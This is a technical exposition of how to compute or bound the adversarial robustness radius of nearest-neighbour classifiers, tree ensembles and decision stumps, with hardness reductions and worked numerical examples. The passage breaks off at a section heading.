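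Algorithms that build the whole Voronoi diagram are therefore practical only in low dimensions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the general running time as O(n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉). *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) cites a matching worst-case count of simplices in the Delaunay triangulation, the dual of the Voronoi diagram, where each simplex corresponds to a corner of the diagram. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, n^⌈d/2⌉ is around 10¹⁸⁷³. Computing the radius doesn't require listing these corners, even though the nearest point of a cell can be a corner, because quadratic programming works directly from the inequalities.

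### One quadratic program per training point

Let u₁, u₂, … be the training points that share the label of x, and let v be a training point with another label. Wang and colleagues find the smallest perturbation that brings x at least as close to v as to every uᵢ:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to (v − uᵢ)·δ ≥ hᵢ for every i, where hᵢ = (‖x − v‖² − ‖x − uᵢ‖²)/2.

The number hᵢ is positive if x is closer to uᵢ than to v. Solving this program for every v and taking the smallest ‖δ‖ gives r*.

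The program compares v only with training points of the input's own class and leaves out the other training points with different labels. This enlarges the region beyond the Voronoi cell of v. The classifier still gives the added points a different label from the input's, because each is closer to v than to any uᵢ. The regions now overlap, but their union is unchanged, and each program has fewer inequalities.

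Computing the radius of a Euclidean 1-nearest-neighbour classifier requires solving at most one convex quadratic program per training point. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1980 that such programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the radius can be computed in polynomial time in any number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first to compute it. Yang and colleagues developed the same approach independently, and credit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell with concurrent work on the 1-nearest-neighbour case.

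For a small example, let x = (0, 0), with own-class training points u₁ = (0, 0) and u₂ = (3, 1) and a single other-class point v = (4, 0). For u₁, the difference v − u₁ is (4, 0) and h₁ is (16 − 0)/2 = 8. For u₂, the difference is (1, −1) and h₂ is (16 − 10)/2 = 3. The constraints are therefore

4δ₁ ≥ 8 and δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 3.

The shortest perturbation that satisfies the first constraint, (2, 0), violates the second, and the shortest that satisfies the second, (1.5, −1.5), violates the first. The shortest perturbation that satisfies both is δ = (2, −1), where the two bisectors meet, so r* = √5 ≈ 2.236. The perturbed point is at distance √5 from all three training points.

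The same constraints give the radius under other norms, with a linear program replacing the quadratic one. In the example, the ℓ∞ radius is 2 and the ℓ1 radius is 3. Limits on the features only add linear inequalities. If neither feature may be negative, for instance, the perturbation (2, −1) is no longer allowed and the ℓ2 radius rises to 3.

This stays tractable because the classifier uses a single neighbour and Euclidean distance. With k neighbours, the number of regions can grow as fast as n^k, and with a non-Euclidean distance, the squared terms no longer cancel.

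### Why straight-line search fails

*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) describes a simpler method, which moves x in a straight line towards each training point of another class until the label changes, and keeps the shortest of these perturbations. Wang and colleagues showed that this method does not always find the optimum for k = 1, contrary to the paper's claim that it does so in O(n) time.

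In the example, moving towards (4, 0) means trying perturbations of the form (t, 0). The constraints become t ≥ 2 and t ≥ 3, so the label changes at distance 3, which is 34% more than the true radius. The shortest way across a bisector is perpendicular to it, in the direction v − uᵢ, but straight-line search moves in the direction v − x. The two directions coincide if x is itself the training point uᵢ, and the method then gives the right answer if no other own-class point is closer than v where the line crosses the bisector. Otherwise the line may approach a bisector at a shallow angle and travel a long way before crossing it.

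Straight-line search can overestimate r* by an arbitrarily large factor. Let x = (0, 0) again, with one own-class point at (9, 3) and one other-class point at (10, 0). The only constraint is δ₁ − 3δ₂ ≥ 5. The search moves along the first axis and returns 5, but the perturbation (0.5, −1.5) also satisfies the constraint and has length 5/√10 ≈ 1.58. With the own-class point at (59, 10) and the other-class point at (60, 0), the search returns 9.5 and the true radius is about 0.95. In general, if the own-class point is at (L − 1, a) and the other-class point is at (L, 0), with L large enough that x keeps its label, the search overestimates r* by a factor of √(1 + a²).

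Straight-line search still gives a valid upper bound on r*, and on ordinary data its error can be moderate. Wang and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, by searching towards ten nearby points from other classes and keeping the smallest distance found. The resulting bound averaged 1.755, while the true radius averaged 1.491.

### The dual problem

An attack only needs one other-class point that x can get close to, but a certified lower bound has to rule out all of them. Wang and colleagues obtain such bounds from the dual of each quadratic program, a maximisation problem whose value never exceeds the minimum of the original. It has one multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each own-class point:

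maximise Σ λᵢhᵢ − ½‖Σ λᵢ(v − uᵢ)‖².

Every choice of multipliers gives a lower bound. Let y = Σ λᵢ(v − uᵢ), and let δ be any perturbation that satisfies the constraints. Multiplying each constraint by its λᵢ and summing gives Σ λᵢhᵢ ≤ y·δ. Since y·δ is at most ½‖y‖² + ½‖δ‖², the dual value is at most ½‖δ‖². If the dual value is D, no perturbation shorter than √(2D) can bring x at least as close to v as to every own-class point.

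If no own-class point coincides with v, the best multipliers give the exact distance, and the optimal perturbation is δ = Σ λᵢ(v − uᵢ). In the first example they are λ₁ = 1/4 and λ₂ = 1, which give D = 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 and so a distance of √5, as before. Both are positive because the solution lies on both bisectors. A constraint that doesn't affect the solution gets a multiplier of zero.

### A lower bound without a solver

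If we allow only one multiplier to be non-zero, we can find its best value by hand. The dual then reduces to the distance from x to a single bisector, hᵢ/‖v − uᵢ‖, or zero if hᵢ is negative. To get as close to v as to every own-class point, x must cross all the bisectors that separate it from v, so it has to move at least as far as the most distant of them. Taking the minimum over all other-class points gives

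r* ≥ min over v of max over i of max(hᵢ, 0)/‖v − uᵢ‖.

Computing this bound requires only distances between points. In the first example, the two bisectors are at distances 8/4 = 2 and 3/√2 ≈ 2.121, so the bound is the larger, 2.121, about 5% below the true radius.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, give a way to check whether the bound is exact. The check uses the v and uᵢ that determine the bound, and the point on their bisector nearest to x. If that point is at least as close to v as to every other own-class point, the bound equals r*. Voráček and Hein report that this happens often in practice. The condition fails in the first example, where the nearest point, (1.5, −1.5), is closer to (0, 0) than to (4, 0).

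They also compare the bound with an older one from 2020 by Saralajew and colleagues, which is half the difference between the distances from x to the nearest other-class point and to the nearest own-class point. Moving x by r changes each distance by at most r, so it can close a gap of at most 2r. The bisector bound is never worse, because

hᵢ/‖v − uᵢ‖ = ½(‖x − v‖ − ‖x − uᵢ‖) · (‖x − v‖ + ‖x − uᵢ‖)/‖v − uᵢ‖,

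and the triangle inequality makes the last factor at least 1. Even if we use only the bisectors with the nearest own-class point, which takes about n distance computations instead of one for every pair of points, the result is at least as large as the older bound.

However, the bisector bound can also fall far below r*, because it uses each constraint separately. If we add a second own-class point at (9, −3) to the example with (9, 3) and (10, 0), the constraints become δ₁ − 3δ₂ ≥ 5 and δ₁ + 3δ₂ ≥ 5. Adding them gives δ₁ ≥ 5, so the radius is 5, although each bisector is only 1.58 away.

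| Own-class points | Other-class point | Half the difference | Bisector bound | r* | Straight-line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (3, 1) | (4, 0) | 2 | 2.121 | 2.236 | 3 |
| (9, 3) | (10, 0) | 0.26 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 5 |
| (9, 3), (9, −3) | (10, 0) | 0.26 | 1.58 | 5 | 5 |

The last two rows have the same lower and upper bounds, although one radius is more than three times the other. Replacing 3 with a larger number, and moving the points further from x to compensate, makes this ratio as large as we like. So neither shortcut has a finite approximation ratio, even though the exact radius takes polynomial time to compute.

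### Avoiding most of the programs

Solving a program for every other-class point can still be slow. According to *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), the method of Yang and colleagues takes too much computation for real-world datasets, because it solves many quadratic programs with many constraints in high dimension.

 

Wang and colleagues avoid most of this work by using the bisector bound as a filter. They sort the other-class points by distance from x and solve the programs in that order, keeping the shortest perturbation found so far. Before solving each program, they compute the bound for its point v, using only a few own-class points. If the bound is larger than the current best, v cannot improve on it and they skip the program. Suppose the first example had another other-class point at (0, 8). Its bisector with (0, 0) is at distance 4, which is more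 than 2.236, so they would skip its program. On MNIST, each test image has about 54,000 other-class points, but they had to solve only 2.53 programs on average. Without the sorting, the average was 25.49.

A similar test removes constraints from the programs that remain. If x is on v's side of a bisector and further from it than the length of the optimal perturbation, the bisector's constraint cannot affect the solution. The optimal length is not known in advance, but ‖x − v‖ is an upper bound on it, since moving x to v satisfies every constraint.

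To solve a program, the method starts with all multipliers at zero and repeatedly adjusts the one expected to improve the dual value most. In the first example, the successive dual values give lower bounds of 2, 2.121, 2.179 and 2.208, which approach 2.236. Stopping at any step still gives a valid bound for that v. The method suits these programs because few constraints matter at the solution. In 100 programs from MNIST, about 50 of the 7,613 multipliers were non-zero on average. With 6,000 training points, a commercial solver took 20 seconds for a single program, while the combined method handled all of them in 3 seconds.

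## Tree ensembles: why the radius becomes NP-hard

The radius of a single decision tree is the distance from the input to the nearest leaf box with a different label. In an ensemble, the label depends on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. K trees with n leaves each allow up to n^K combinations of leaves, or about 10¹² for twenty trees with four leaves each. Some combinations are impossible because no input lies in all their boxes. Searching the rest would be slow, and Kantchelian and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute the radius of every ensemble in polynomial time unless P = NP.

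### The reduction from 3-SAT

Their proof translates a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into an ensemble of m trees. Each variable becomes a feature. The variable is true if the feature is above 0.5 and false otherwise, so every input represents a truth assignment.

Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after another. If a test shows that the clause is true, the path ends at one of three leaves with value +1. If none of the tests does, the path ends at the fourth leaf, which has value −m.

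Suppose that an input makes f of the m clauses false. The true clauses contribute m − f and the false ones contribute −fm, so the sum is

(m − f) − fm = m − f(m + 1).

If every clause is true, the sum is m. If any clause is false, its tree contributes −m and the other m − 1 trees contribute at most 1 each, so the sum is at most −1. The ensemble therefore predicts the positive class for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

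For example, take the clauses "p or q or r", "q or r or not s" and "not p or not q or s". The first tree tests p, then q, then r, and returns −3 only if all three are false.

| Input (p, q, r, s) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | −3 | −3 | +1 | −5 | − |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | − |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | − |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | + |

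The last row satisfies the formula and differs from the first row only in r, so the ℓ0 radius at (0, 0, 0, 1) is 1. Under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ the radius is 0.5, because r becomes true as soon as its feature passes the threshold.

One unsatisfiable formula consists of all eight clauses that contain each of p, q and r, negated or not. Each assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so at every input the sum is 8 − 9 = −1 and the radius is infinite.

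We can use an algorithm for the radius to decide 3-SAT. We first evaluate the ensemble at any input, such as all zeros. If the sum is positive, that input satisfies the formula. Otherwise we compute r* at that input, and the formula is satisfiable if and only if r* is finite.

### What the proof covers

The proof shows that the feasibility question is NP-complete without using a distance, so the radius is NP-hard to compute under every norm, and also when changes to different features are weighted differently. It remains NP-hard if the features are limited to the range from 0 to 1, or to the two values 0 and 1, because every assignment still has an input that represents it. Approximating the radius within any finite ratio is also NP-hard, because it requires telling finite radii from infinite ones. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) builds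 similar clause trees to study approximation algorithms.

This hardness is stronger than the weak NP-hardness of linear models with yes/no features and unequal costs. Here the largest number in the ensemble is m, the number of trees, so the problem stays NP-hard even with small numbers and has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP.

The problem remains hard even without the value −m. *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)* (2022) gives each clause a tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, and adds m single-leaf trees that always vote 0. The vote is tied exactly when all m clauses are true. With only m − 1 constant trees, the tie becomes a majority of one, so feasibility is NP-complete for a plain majority vote too. The paper also points out that there are as many tied inputs as satisfying assignments. Counting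 the tied inputs is therefore #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

Other problems on tree ensembles are also hard. In *Optimization of Tree Ensembles*, Mišić (2017) proved that it is NP-hard to find the input with the highest predicted value, such as the drug compound that a random forest rates best. An algorithm for this problem would also answer the feasibility question, since some input gets the positive label exactly when the maximum is above zero. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) proved that detecting a glitch is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. A glitch occurs when the output jumps one way and back again as a single feature rises slightly. For example, a model might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65.

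### Trees of depth 2 are enough

The trees in the 3-SAT reduction have depth 3. Using clauses with two conditions would reduce the depth to 2, but the same construction would no longer prove NP-hardness, because a linear-time algorithm can decide whether all the clauses can be true at once. Deciding whether at least k of them can be true at once, a problem called MAX-2-SAT, is NP-complete, and an ensemble can encode this problem because it adds up the votes of its trees.

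The following proof does not come from a published paper. For each of the m clauses, we build a tree that tests its two variables and returns −1 if the clause is false and +1 if it is true. If s clauses are true, the trees add up to s − (m − s) = 2s − m. We then add a constant tree with value m − 2k + 1, which makes the total

2s − 2k + 1.

This is at least 1 if s ≥ k and at most −1 otherwise. The ensemble therefore classifies some input as positive exactly when some assignment makes at least k clauses true. To get a plain majority vote, we replace the constant tree with |m − 2k + 1| single-leaf trees that all vote +1 or all vote −1, matching the constant's sign. The total number of trees is then odd, so no vote can tie.

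For example, take the five clauses "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q", "not p or not q" and "p or r", with k = 4. Any assignment makes exactly three of the first four true, so no assignment makes all five true. The constant is 5 − 8 + 1 = −2. With every variable false, three clauses are true and two are false, so the total is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. Setting r to true makes a fourth clause true and raises the total to +1.

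In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem in a different way. They show that feasibility is NP-hard for majority votes over yes/no features even if every tree has at most five nodes (two tests and three leaves). They reduce from the multicoloured clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another, given that its vertices have k colours and no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

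Each vertex becomes a feature, and setting it to 1 selects the vertex. If the graph has n vertices and N pairs of vertices without an edge, the ensemble contains

- n identical trees for each of the N pairs, which vote no if both vertices are selected and yes otherwise,
- one tree for each vertex, which votes yes if that vertex is selected,
- nN − n + 2k − 1 constant trees that vote no.

There are 2nN + 2k − 1 trees, so a majority needs nN + k votes. Selecting a clique of k vertices gets exactly that many. Selecting two vertices with no edge between them loses at least n votes, as many as all the vertex trees together can supply. A clique of fewer than k vertices gets too few votes, and no clique can have more than k vertices because its vertices all have different colours.

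Suppose the graph has a red vertex a, blue vertices b and c, and one edge between a and b. Then n = 3, N = 2 and k = 2, so there are 15 trees and a majority is 8. Selecting a and b gets 6 + 2 = 8 votes, selecting only a gets 7, and selecting a and c gets 3 + 2 = 5.

In this construction, the ℓ0 radius at the input with nothing selected is k if the graph has such a clique and infinite if it doesn't.

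### Why the argument fails for stumps

If we group the stumps of an ensemble by the feature they test, the total becomes

g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d),

where each gᵢ is a step function of a single feature. To find the largest possible total, we choose the best value for each feature separately. Only the thresholds matter, so sorting them is enough, and the feasibility question takes polynomial time.

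Stumps can't represent even one of the two-condition clauses. The clause "p or q" needs a total of −1 when both variables are false and +1 in the other three cases. Any number of stumps on p and q add up to a function of the form g(p) + h(q). The totals of such a function for "both true" and "both false" have the same sum as its totals for the two mixed cases, because each value of g and h appears once in each sum. For the clause, these sums would have to be 0 and 2.

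So feasibility becomes NP-complete between depth 1 and depth 2. This doesn't settle how hard the radius itself is for stumps.

### Leaves as the vertices of a graph

The reductions show that the radius is hard to compute for some ensembles. Chen and colleagues locate the difficulty more precisely by translating the radius into a question about cliques in a graph. Each leaf of each tree becomes a vertex, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Two leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique has at most one leaf from each tree. In an ensemble of K trees, a K-clique therefore contains exactly one leaf from every tree.

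Every input gives a K-clique, because it lies in the boxes of all the leaves it reaches. Conversely, every K-clique gives an input. Its edges guarantee that any two of its boxes have a point in common, and when this is true of a set of boxes, some point lies in all of them. This is not true of all shapes. For example, each side of a triangle meets the other two, but no point lies on all three.

To prove this, consider a single feature. Each box restricts it to an interval that contains everything above a lower limit and up to an upper limit. Since the boxes overlap pairwise, so do these intervals. Let L be the largest lower limit and R the smallest upper limit. The interval with lower limit L overlaps the interval with upper limit R, so L < R, and every number above L and up to R lies in all the intervals. Choosing such a number for each feature gives a point that lies in every box.

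The intersection of the boxes in a K-clique is again a box. Every input in it reaches the same leaves and so gets the same total. This leads to a formula like the one for a single tree:

r* = the smallest distance from x to the common box of a K-clique whose total has the other sign.

For an example, take three trees on two features.

| Tree | Leaf | Box | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | x₁ ≤ 4 | −2 |
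| 1 | B | x₁ > 4 | +1 |
| 2 | C | x₂ ≤ 3 | −1 |
| 2 | D | x₂ > 3 | +1 |
| 3 | E | x₁ ≤ 7 | −1 |
| 3 | F | x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 5 | +2 |
| 3 | G | x₁ > 7, x₂ > 5 | −3 |

There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Leaf A doesn't overlap F or G, and C doesn't overlap G, so five of these combinations are ruled out and seven 3-cliques remain. The input (3, 1) reaches A, C and E, with a total of −4. Three of the seven cliques have a positive total.

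| Clique | Common box | Total | Change from (3, 1) | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, D, E | 4 < x₁ ≤ 7, x₂ > 3 | +1 | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 2 |
| B, C, F | x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 3 | +2 | (4, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B, D, F | x₁ > 7, 3 < x₂ ≤ 5 | +4 | (4, 2) | 2 | 6 | 4.47 | 4 |

The ℓ0 radius is 1, from the second clique, and the first clique gives the radius under the other norms.

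Chen and colleagues work with the ℓ∞ decision problem, where they can discard leaves before looking for cliques. The inputs within ε of x under ℓ∞ form a box. If every leaf box in a K-clique intersects that box, the same proof shows that the leaf boxes share a point within ε of x. So they can remove every leaf further than ε from x and look for a K-clique with the other sign among the rest. This shortcut isn't exact for ℓ2. If x is the origin and ε = 1.2, the boxes x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 1 both come within ε of x, but their intersection is √2 ≈ 1.41 away. For ℓ2 we therefore have to measure the distance to the intersection of the leaf boxes.

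### How many cliques there can be

A K-clique contains one leaf from each of the K trees, and each tree has at most n leaves, so there are at most n^K K-cliques. A second bound depends on the number of features d. Each tree has at most n − 1 tests, so the K trees have at most K(n − 1) thresholds. These thresholds divide each feature's axis into at most Kn intervals, which cuts the space into a grid of at most (Kn)^d cells. All the inputs in a cell reach the same leaves, so there are no more K-cliques than cells. The example has thresholds 4 and 7 on the first feature and 3 and 5 on the second, so its grid has nine cells, compared with seven cliques.

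Chen and colleagues use a general theorem about graphs of overlapping boxes, which gives a slightly larger bound of O((2Kn)^d). They conclude that exact verification takes

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)} time.

This is polynomial if either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed. With two features, for example, an ensemble of 200 trees with 256 leaves each has at most 51,000 thresholds. The grid has at most about 650 million cells, when the thresholds are divided equally between the two features. If K and d both grow, both bounds are exponential. They have to be for the 3-SAT ensembles, which have one tree per clause and one feature per variable.

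Chen and colleagues trained a model with four trees of depth 6 on a breast-cancer dataset. Each tree has at most 64 leaves, so there are at most 64⁴, or about 17 million, combinations of one leaf per tree. Their MNIST model has 200 trees of depth 8 on 784 features, so the bound n^K is about 10⁴⁸² and the bound (2Kn)^d is about 10³⁹²⁸. The actual number of cliques can be far smaller than either bound.

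Their algorithm finds the cliques by adding one tree at a time. It intersects every leaf box of the first tree with every leaf box of the second and keeps the intersections that aren't empty. These are also boxes, so it can treat them as the leaves of one larger tree and intersect them with the leaves of the third. In the example, starting with trees 1 and 3 gives six pairs, four of which overlap, and combining those four with tree 2 takes eight more checks. On large ensembles the list still grows exponentially, so practical methods either use a mixed-integer solver or stop merging early and return a certified lower bound on the radius.

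### Whether the exponents can be avoided

An algorithm that takes n^K time is of little use for more than a handful of trees. A fixed-parameter algorithm, in which the exponent of n does not grow with the number of trees K, would be much better. Ordyniak and colleagues, expanding their 2024 conference paper, show that such an algorithm is very unlikely to exist. Their result applies to the radius because, for yes/no features, their smallest "local contrastive explanation" is the smallest set of features whose change flips the label, and its size is the ℓ0 radius.

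They again start from the multicoloured clique problem, but now use a few large trees instead of many small ones. Each pair of colours has a tree that accepts the input only if the input selects exactly one vertex of each colour and an edge joins the two. There are k(k − 1)/2 such trees, and one fewer constant trees that vote no, so the majority is positive only if every pair of colours passes. For k = 10, this takes 45 + 44 = 89 trees, however large the graph is. The feasibility question is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of trees, even if all the trees test the features in the same order.

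A similar argument, again not from a published paper, shows that feasibility is also W[1]-hard in the exponent d when features can take any real value. We reduce from the problem of finding a clique with one vertex of each of k colours. We use one feature per colour and divide its axis into one interval per vertex of that colour, so every input selects exactly one vertex of each colour. For each pair of differently coloured vertices without an edge between them, a tree with four tests returns minus the number of trees if the input selects both, and +1 otherwise. As in the 3-SAT reduction, the sum is positive exactly when no such pair is selected, which means that the k selected vertices form a clique. The ensemble has only k features, so the hardness in k carries over to d. Yes/no features are easier in this respect because there are only 2^d inputs to try.

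Knowing that the radius is small doesn't help much either. For yes/no features, trying every set of up to r features finds an ℓ0 radius of r, but takes about d^r evaluations. With d = 1,000, there are 499,500 sets of two features and about 8 × 10¹² sets of five. The reduction with five-node trees shows that the problem is W[1]-hard in r, because the radius there equals the clique size.

Ordyniak and colleagues do find a fixed-parameter algorithm for when the number of trees and the number of leaves with the rarer label in each tree are both small. For example, a fraud model might have a few large trees, each with hundreds of leaves but only three labelled "fraud". They translate such an ensemble into a logic circuit with one gate for each rare leaf and a single majority gate. A general theorem about circuits with this simple structure then gives the algorithm.

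| What is small | Cost of finding the ℓ0 radius with yes/no features |
|---|---|
| number of trees is 1 | polynomial |
| number of trees K | about n^K, and W[1]-hard in K |
| size of each tree (at most five nodes) | NP-hard |
| the radius r | about d^r, and W[1]-hard in r |
| both K and r | W[1]-hard in the two together |
| K and the number of rarer leaves per tree | fixed-parameter tractable |

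## Stumps and large-spread ensembles: hardness that depends on the norm

We can decide whether a sum of stumps ever predicts the other label by choosing the best value of each feature separately. To find the radius, we also have to combine the distances that the features move, and how hard this is depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, each feature can use the whole perturbation budget regardless of the others, whereas under ℓ1 and ℓ2, moving one feature leaves less of the budget for the rest.

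For example, suppose the score is −10 and the label changes when the score rises above 0. Feature A has a threshold at distance 1, and crossing it raises the score by 4. Crossing feature B's threshold, at distance 2, raises the score by 6, and crossing feature C's, at distance 3, raises it by 7.

| Features moved | New score | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | – | – | – | – |
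| A, C | +1 | 2 | 4 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 3 |
| B, C | +3 | 2 | 5 | √13 ≈ 3.61 | 3 |
| A, B, C | +7 | 3 | 6 | √14 ≈ 3.74 | 3 |

No single feature is enough, and A and B together only bring the score to 0. The radius is therefore 2 under ℓ0, 4 under ℓ1, √10 under ℓ2 and 3 under ℓ∞.

### Sorting is enough for ℓ∞ and ℓ0

Under ℓ∞ with budget ε, the largest possible rise in the score is the sum of the largest rises that the individual features can produce. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this to solve the decision problem exactly. For each feature, the method sorts the thresholds within reach and checks the score on each interval between them. With T stumps, this takes O(T log T) time.

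The total can change only when ε passes the distance from the input to some threshold, so r* must be one of at most T distances. Andriushchenko and Hein try these in increasing order until the label changes, which takes O(T² log T) time because each attempt recomputes the total from scratch. We can avoid the repetition by sorting the distances once and keeping a running total. Whenever a new threshold comes within reach, we update the best rise for its feature. This method takes O(T log T) time. In the example, the score goes from −10 to −6 at distance 1, to 0 at distance 2 and to +7 at distance 3, so r* is 3.

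The largest rise from a feature may come from moving it less than the full distance allowed. If A had a second threshold at distance 2.5 that lowered the score by 5, we would ignore it, because we can stop moving A after it crosses the first.

With several classes, each class has its own sum of stumps. The difference between two classes' scores is also a sum of stumps, so Andriushchenko and Hein repeat the check against each of the other classes, much as for a linear classifier.

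The check is fast enough to use during training. On MNIST images of the digits 2 and 6, ordinary stumps misclassified 1.7% of the test images, but an ℓ∞ change of up to 0.3 per pixel could raise the error to 99.9%. Andriushchenko and Hein trained new stumps to minimise the exact worst-case loss under changes of this size. The ordinary error rose to 3.0%, and the worst-case error fell to 9.2%.

For ℓ0 we sort the features by the largest rise in score each can produce, rather than by distance, because a changed feature can take any value. We then change the features with the largest rises first. In the example, C and B raise the score by 13, so two features are enough. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a running time of O(T + d log d) for d features.

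The ℓ0 method was applied to ensembles of 20 stumps trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's ℓ∞ procedure. On a diabetes dataset, changing one feature was enough to flip every correctly classified test example. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 5, the prediction withstood changes to 3.33 pixels on average. Training against small changes to every feature therefore gives no guarantee against a large change to one of them.

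### A shared budget leads to the knapsack problem

Under ℓp with finite p, a perturbation stays within the budget if

|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p ≤ ε^p.

If each feature has one threshold, crossing it corresponds to packing an item whose weight is the distance to the threshold raised to the power p and whose value is the rise in the score. We want the lightest set of items that raises the score enough to change the prediction. This is the same knapsack problem as for linear models with yes/no features whose changes count unequally toward the size of the perturbation, except that here the features are continuous and the item weights come from the norm itself.

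The best selection can differ between ℓ1 and ℓ2. Suppose the example had a fourth feature, D, with a threshold at distance 3.5 that raises the score by 11. Moving D alone would reduce the ℓ1 radius from 4 to 3.5. Under ℓ2, moving A and C would still be better, because √10 is less than 3.5.

Wang and colleagues prove that the decision problem for sums of stumps is NP-complete for every finite p > 0. They reduce from a knapsack problem with whole-number weights wᵢ and values vᵢ, which asks whether some set of items has total weight at most C and total value at least D. Each item becomes a stump on its own feature. The stump's threshold is at distance wᵢ^(1/p) from the input, and crossing it raises the score by vᵢ.

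The published proof doesn't handle ties carefully, but we can repair it by starting the score at ½ − D and setting the budget to (C + ½)^(1/p). The score then becomes positive exactly when the selected items are worth at least D. The extra ½ in the budget is enough for every selection of weight C to go slightly past its thresholds, but not for a selection of weight C + 1. It also leaves room to round the distances, which we need to do because they are roots when p is greater than 1.

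As with linear models, the problem is only weakly NP-hard, because we can solve it with a table if the numbers are small. For the ℓ1 radius in the example, we build the table one feature at a time, recording the largest rise in the score for each budget.

| Features available | Budget 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, B | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 11 |

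The final entry is 11, which is 7 from C plus 4 from A using the remaining budget of 1. It is the first entry to exceed 10, so r* is 4. For ℓ2, we index the table by squared distance, to which the three features add 1, 4 and 9. The rise first exceeds 10 at a squared distance of 10. If a feature has several thresholds, we try each of them when we add that feature and keep the best result.

We can also index the table by the rise in the score and store the size of the smallest perturbation that achieves it. This is fast when the leaf values are small whole numbers, even if the distances have many digits. For example, the score in a majority vote of T stumps can change by at most 2T, so computing the radius takes polynomial time under all four norms. The problem is hard only when both the distances and the leaf values can be large numbers.

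Distances in trained models are rarely whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues divide the budget into steps of size ν and in effect round each distance down to a multiple of ν. Rounding down never overstates a distance, so the result is a certified lower bound on the radius. Under ℓ1, each changed feature adds an error of at most ν, so with 20 stumps and ν = 0.005 the bound is at most 0.1 below the true radius.

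The error was small in their experiments. The share of test examples that the method failed to certify under ℓ1 matched the exact share, computed with an integer-programming solver, on two datasets and differed from it by at most 0.1 percentage points on the other three. We can also get an FPTAS by rounding relative to the size of the optimum, as for linear models.

### Trees whose thresholds are far apart

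For larger trees, analysing each tree separately and combining the results gives only a bound in general, because flipping two trees may require opposite changes to the same feature. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that take a majority vote. The first tests whether x₁ ≤ 10 and the second whether x₁ ≤ 12. If x₁ is 11 and can change by up to 2, lowering it flips the first tree and raising it flips the second. No change flips both, so the majority stays the same even though two of the three trees can each be fooled.

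Calzavara and colleagues rule out such conflicts by requiring thresholds to be far apart. An ensemble is *large-spread* for a budget k if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. A feature with value x₁ can move only between x₁ − k and x₁ + k, an interval of length 2k, which is too short to contain thresholds from two different trees. For a budget of 2, thresholds at 12 and 17 are far enough apart. If x₁ is 14, a change can affect only the tree with threshold 12, and if x₁ is 16, only the tree with threshold 17.

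Thresholds within the same tree can be arbitrarily close together. But under ℓ0, a changed feature can move any distance, so the definition does not allow any two trees to share a feature.

In a large-spread ensemble, the smallest changes that affect different trees involve different features, so we can combine them without one undoing another. The total distance is the sum of the separate distances under ℓ0 and ℓ1, the square root of the sum of their squares under ℓ2, and the largest of them under ℓ∞.

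The definition of large-spread depends on the budget, so it also limits which radii we can compute. If the smallest gap between thresholds of different trees on the same feature is g, the ensemble is large-spread for every budget below g/2. Binary search over these budgets finds r* if r* is less than g/2. Otherwise it proves only that r* is at least g/2.

### Equal votes

Suppose an odd number m of trees take a majority vote. For each tree, Calzavara and colleagues use the single-tree algorithm to find the distance to the nearest leaf that votes for the other label. The distance is zero if the tree already votes that way. They sort these distances and combine the (m + 1)/2 smallest. The ensemble's label can change within the budget k exactly when the combined distance is at most k.

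This works because every tree contributes one vote, so the trees that need the smallest changes to flip are the best choice under every norm. If A, B and C in the earlier example each cast one vote, flipping A and B would be enough, and the radius would be 3 under ℓ1, √5 under ℓ2 and 2 under ℓ∞. The algorithm takes O(N + m log m) time, where N is the number of nodes in the whole ensemble.

### Unequal leaf values

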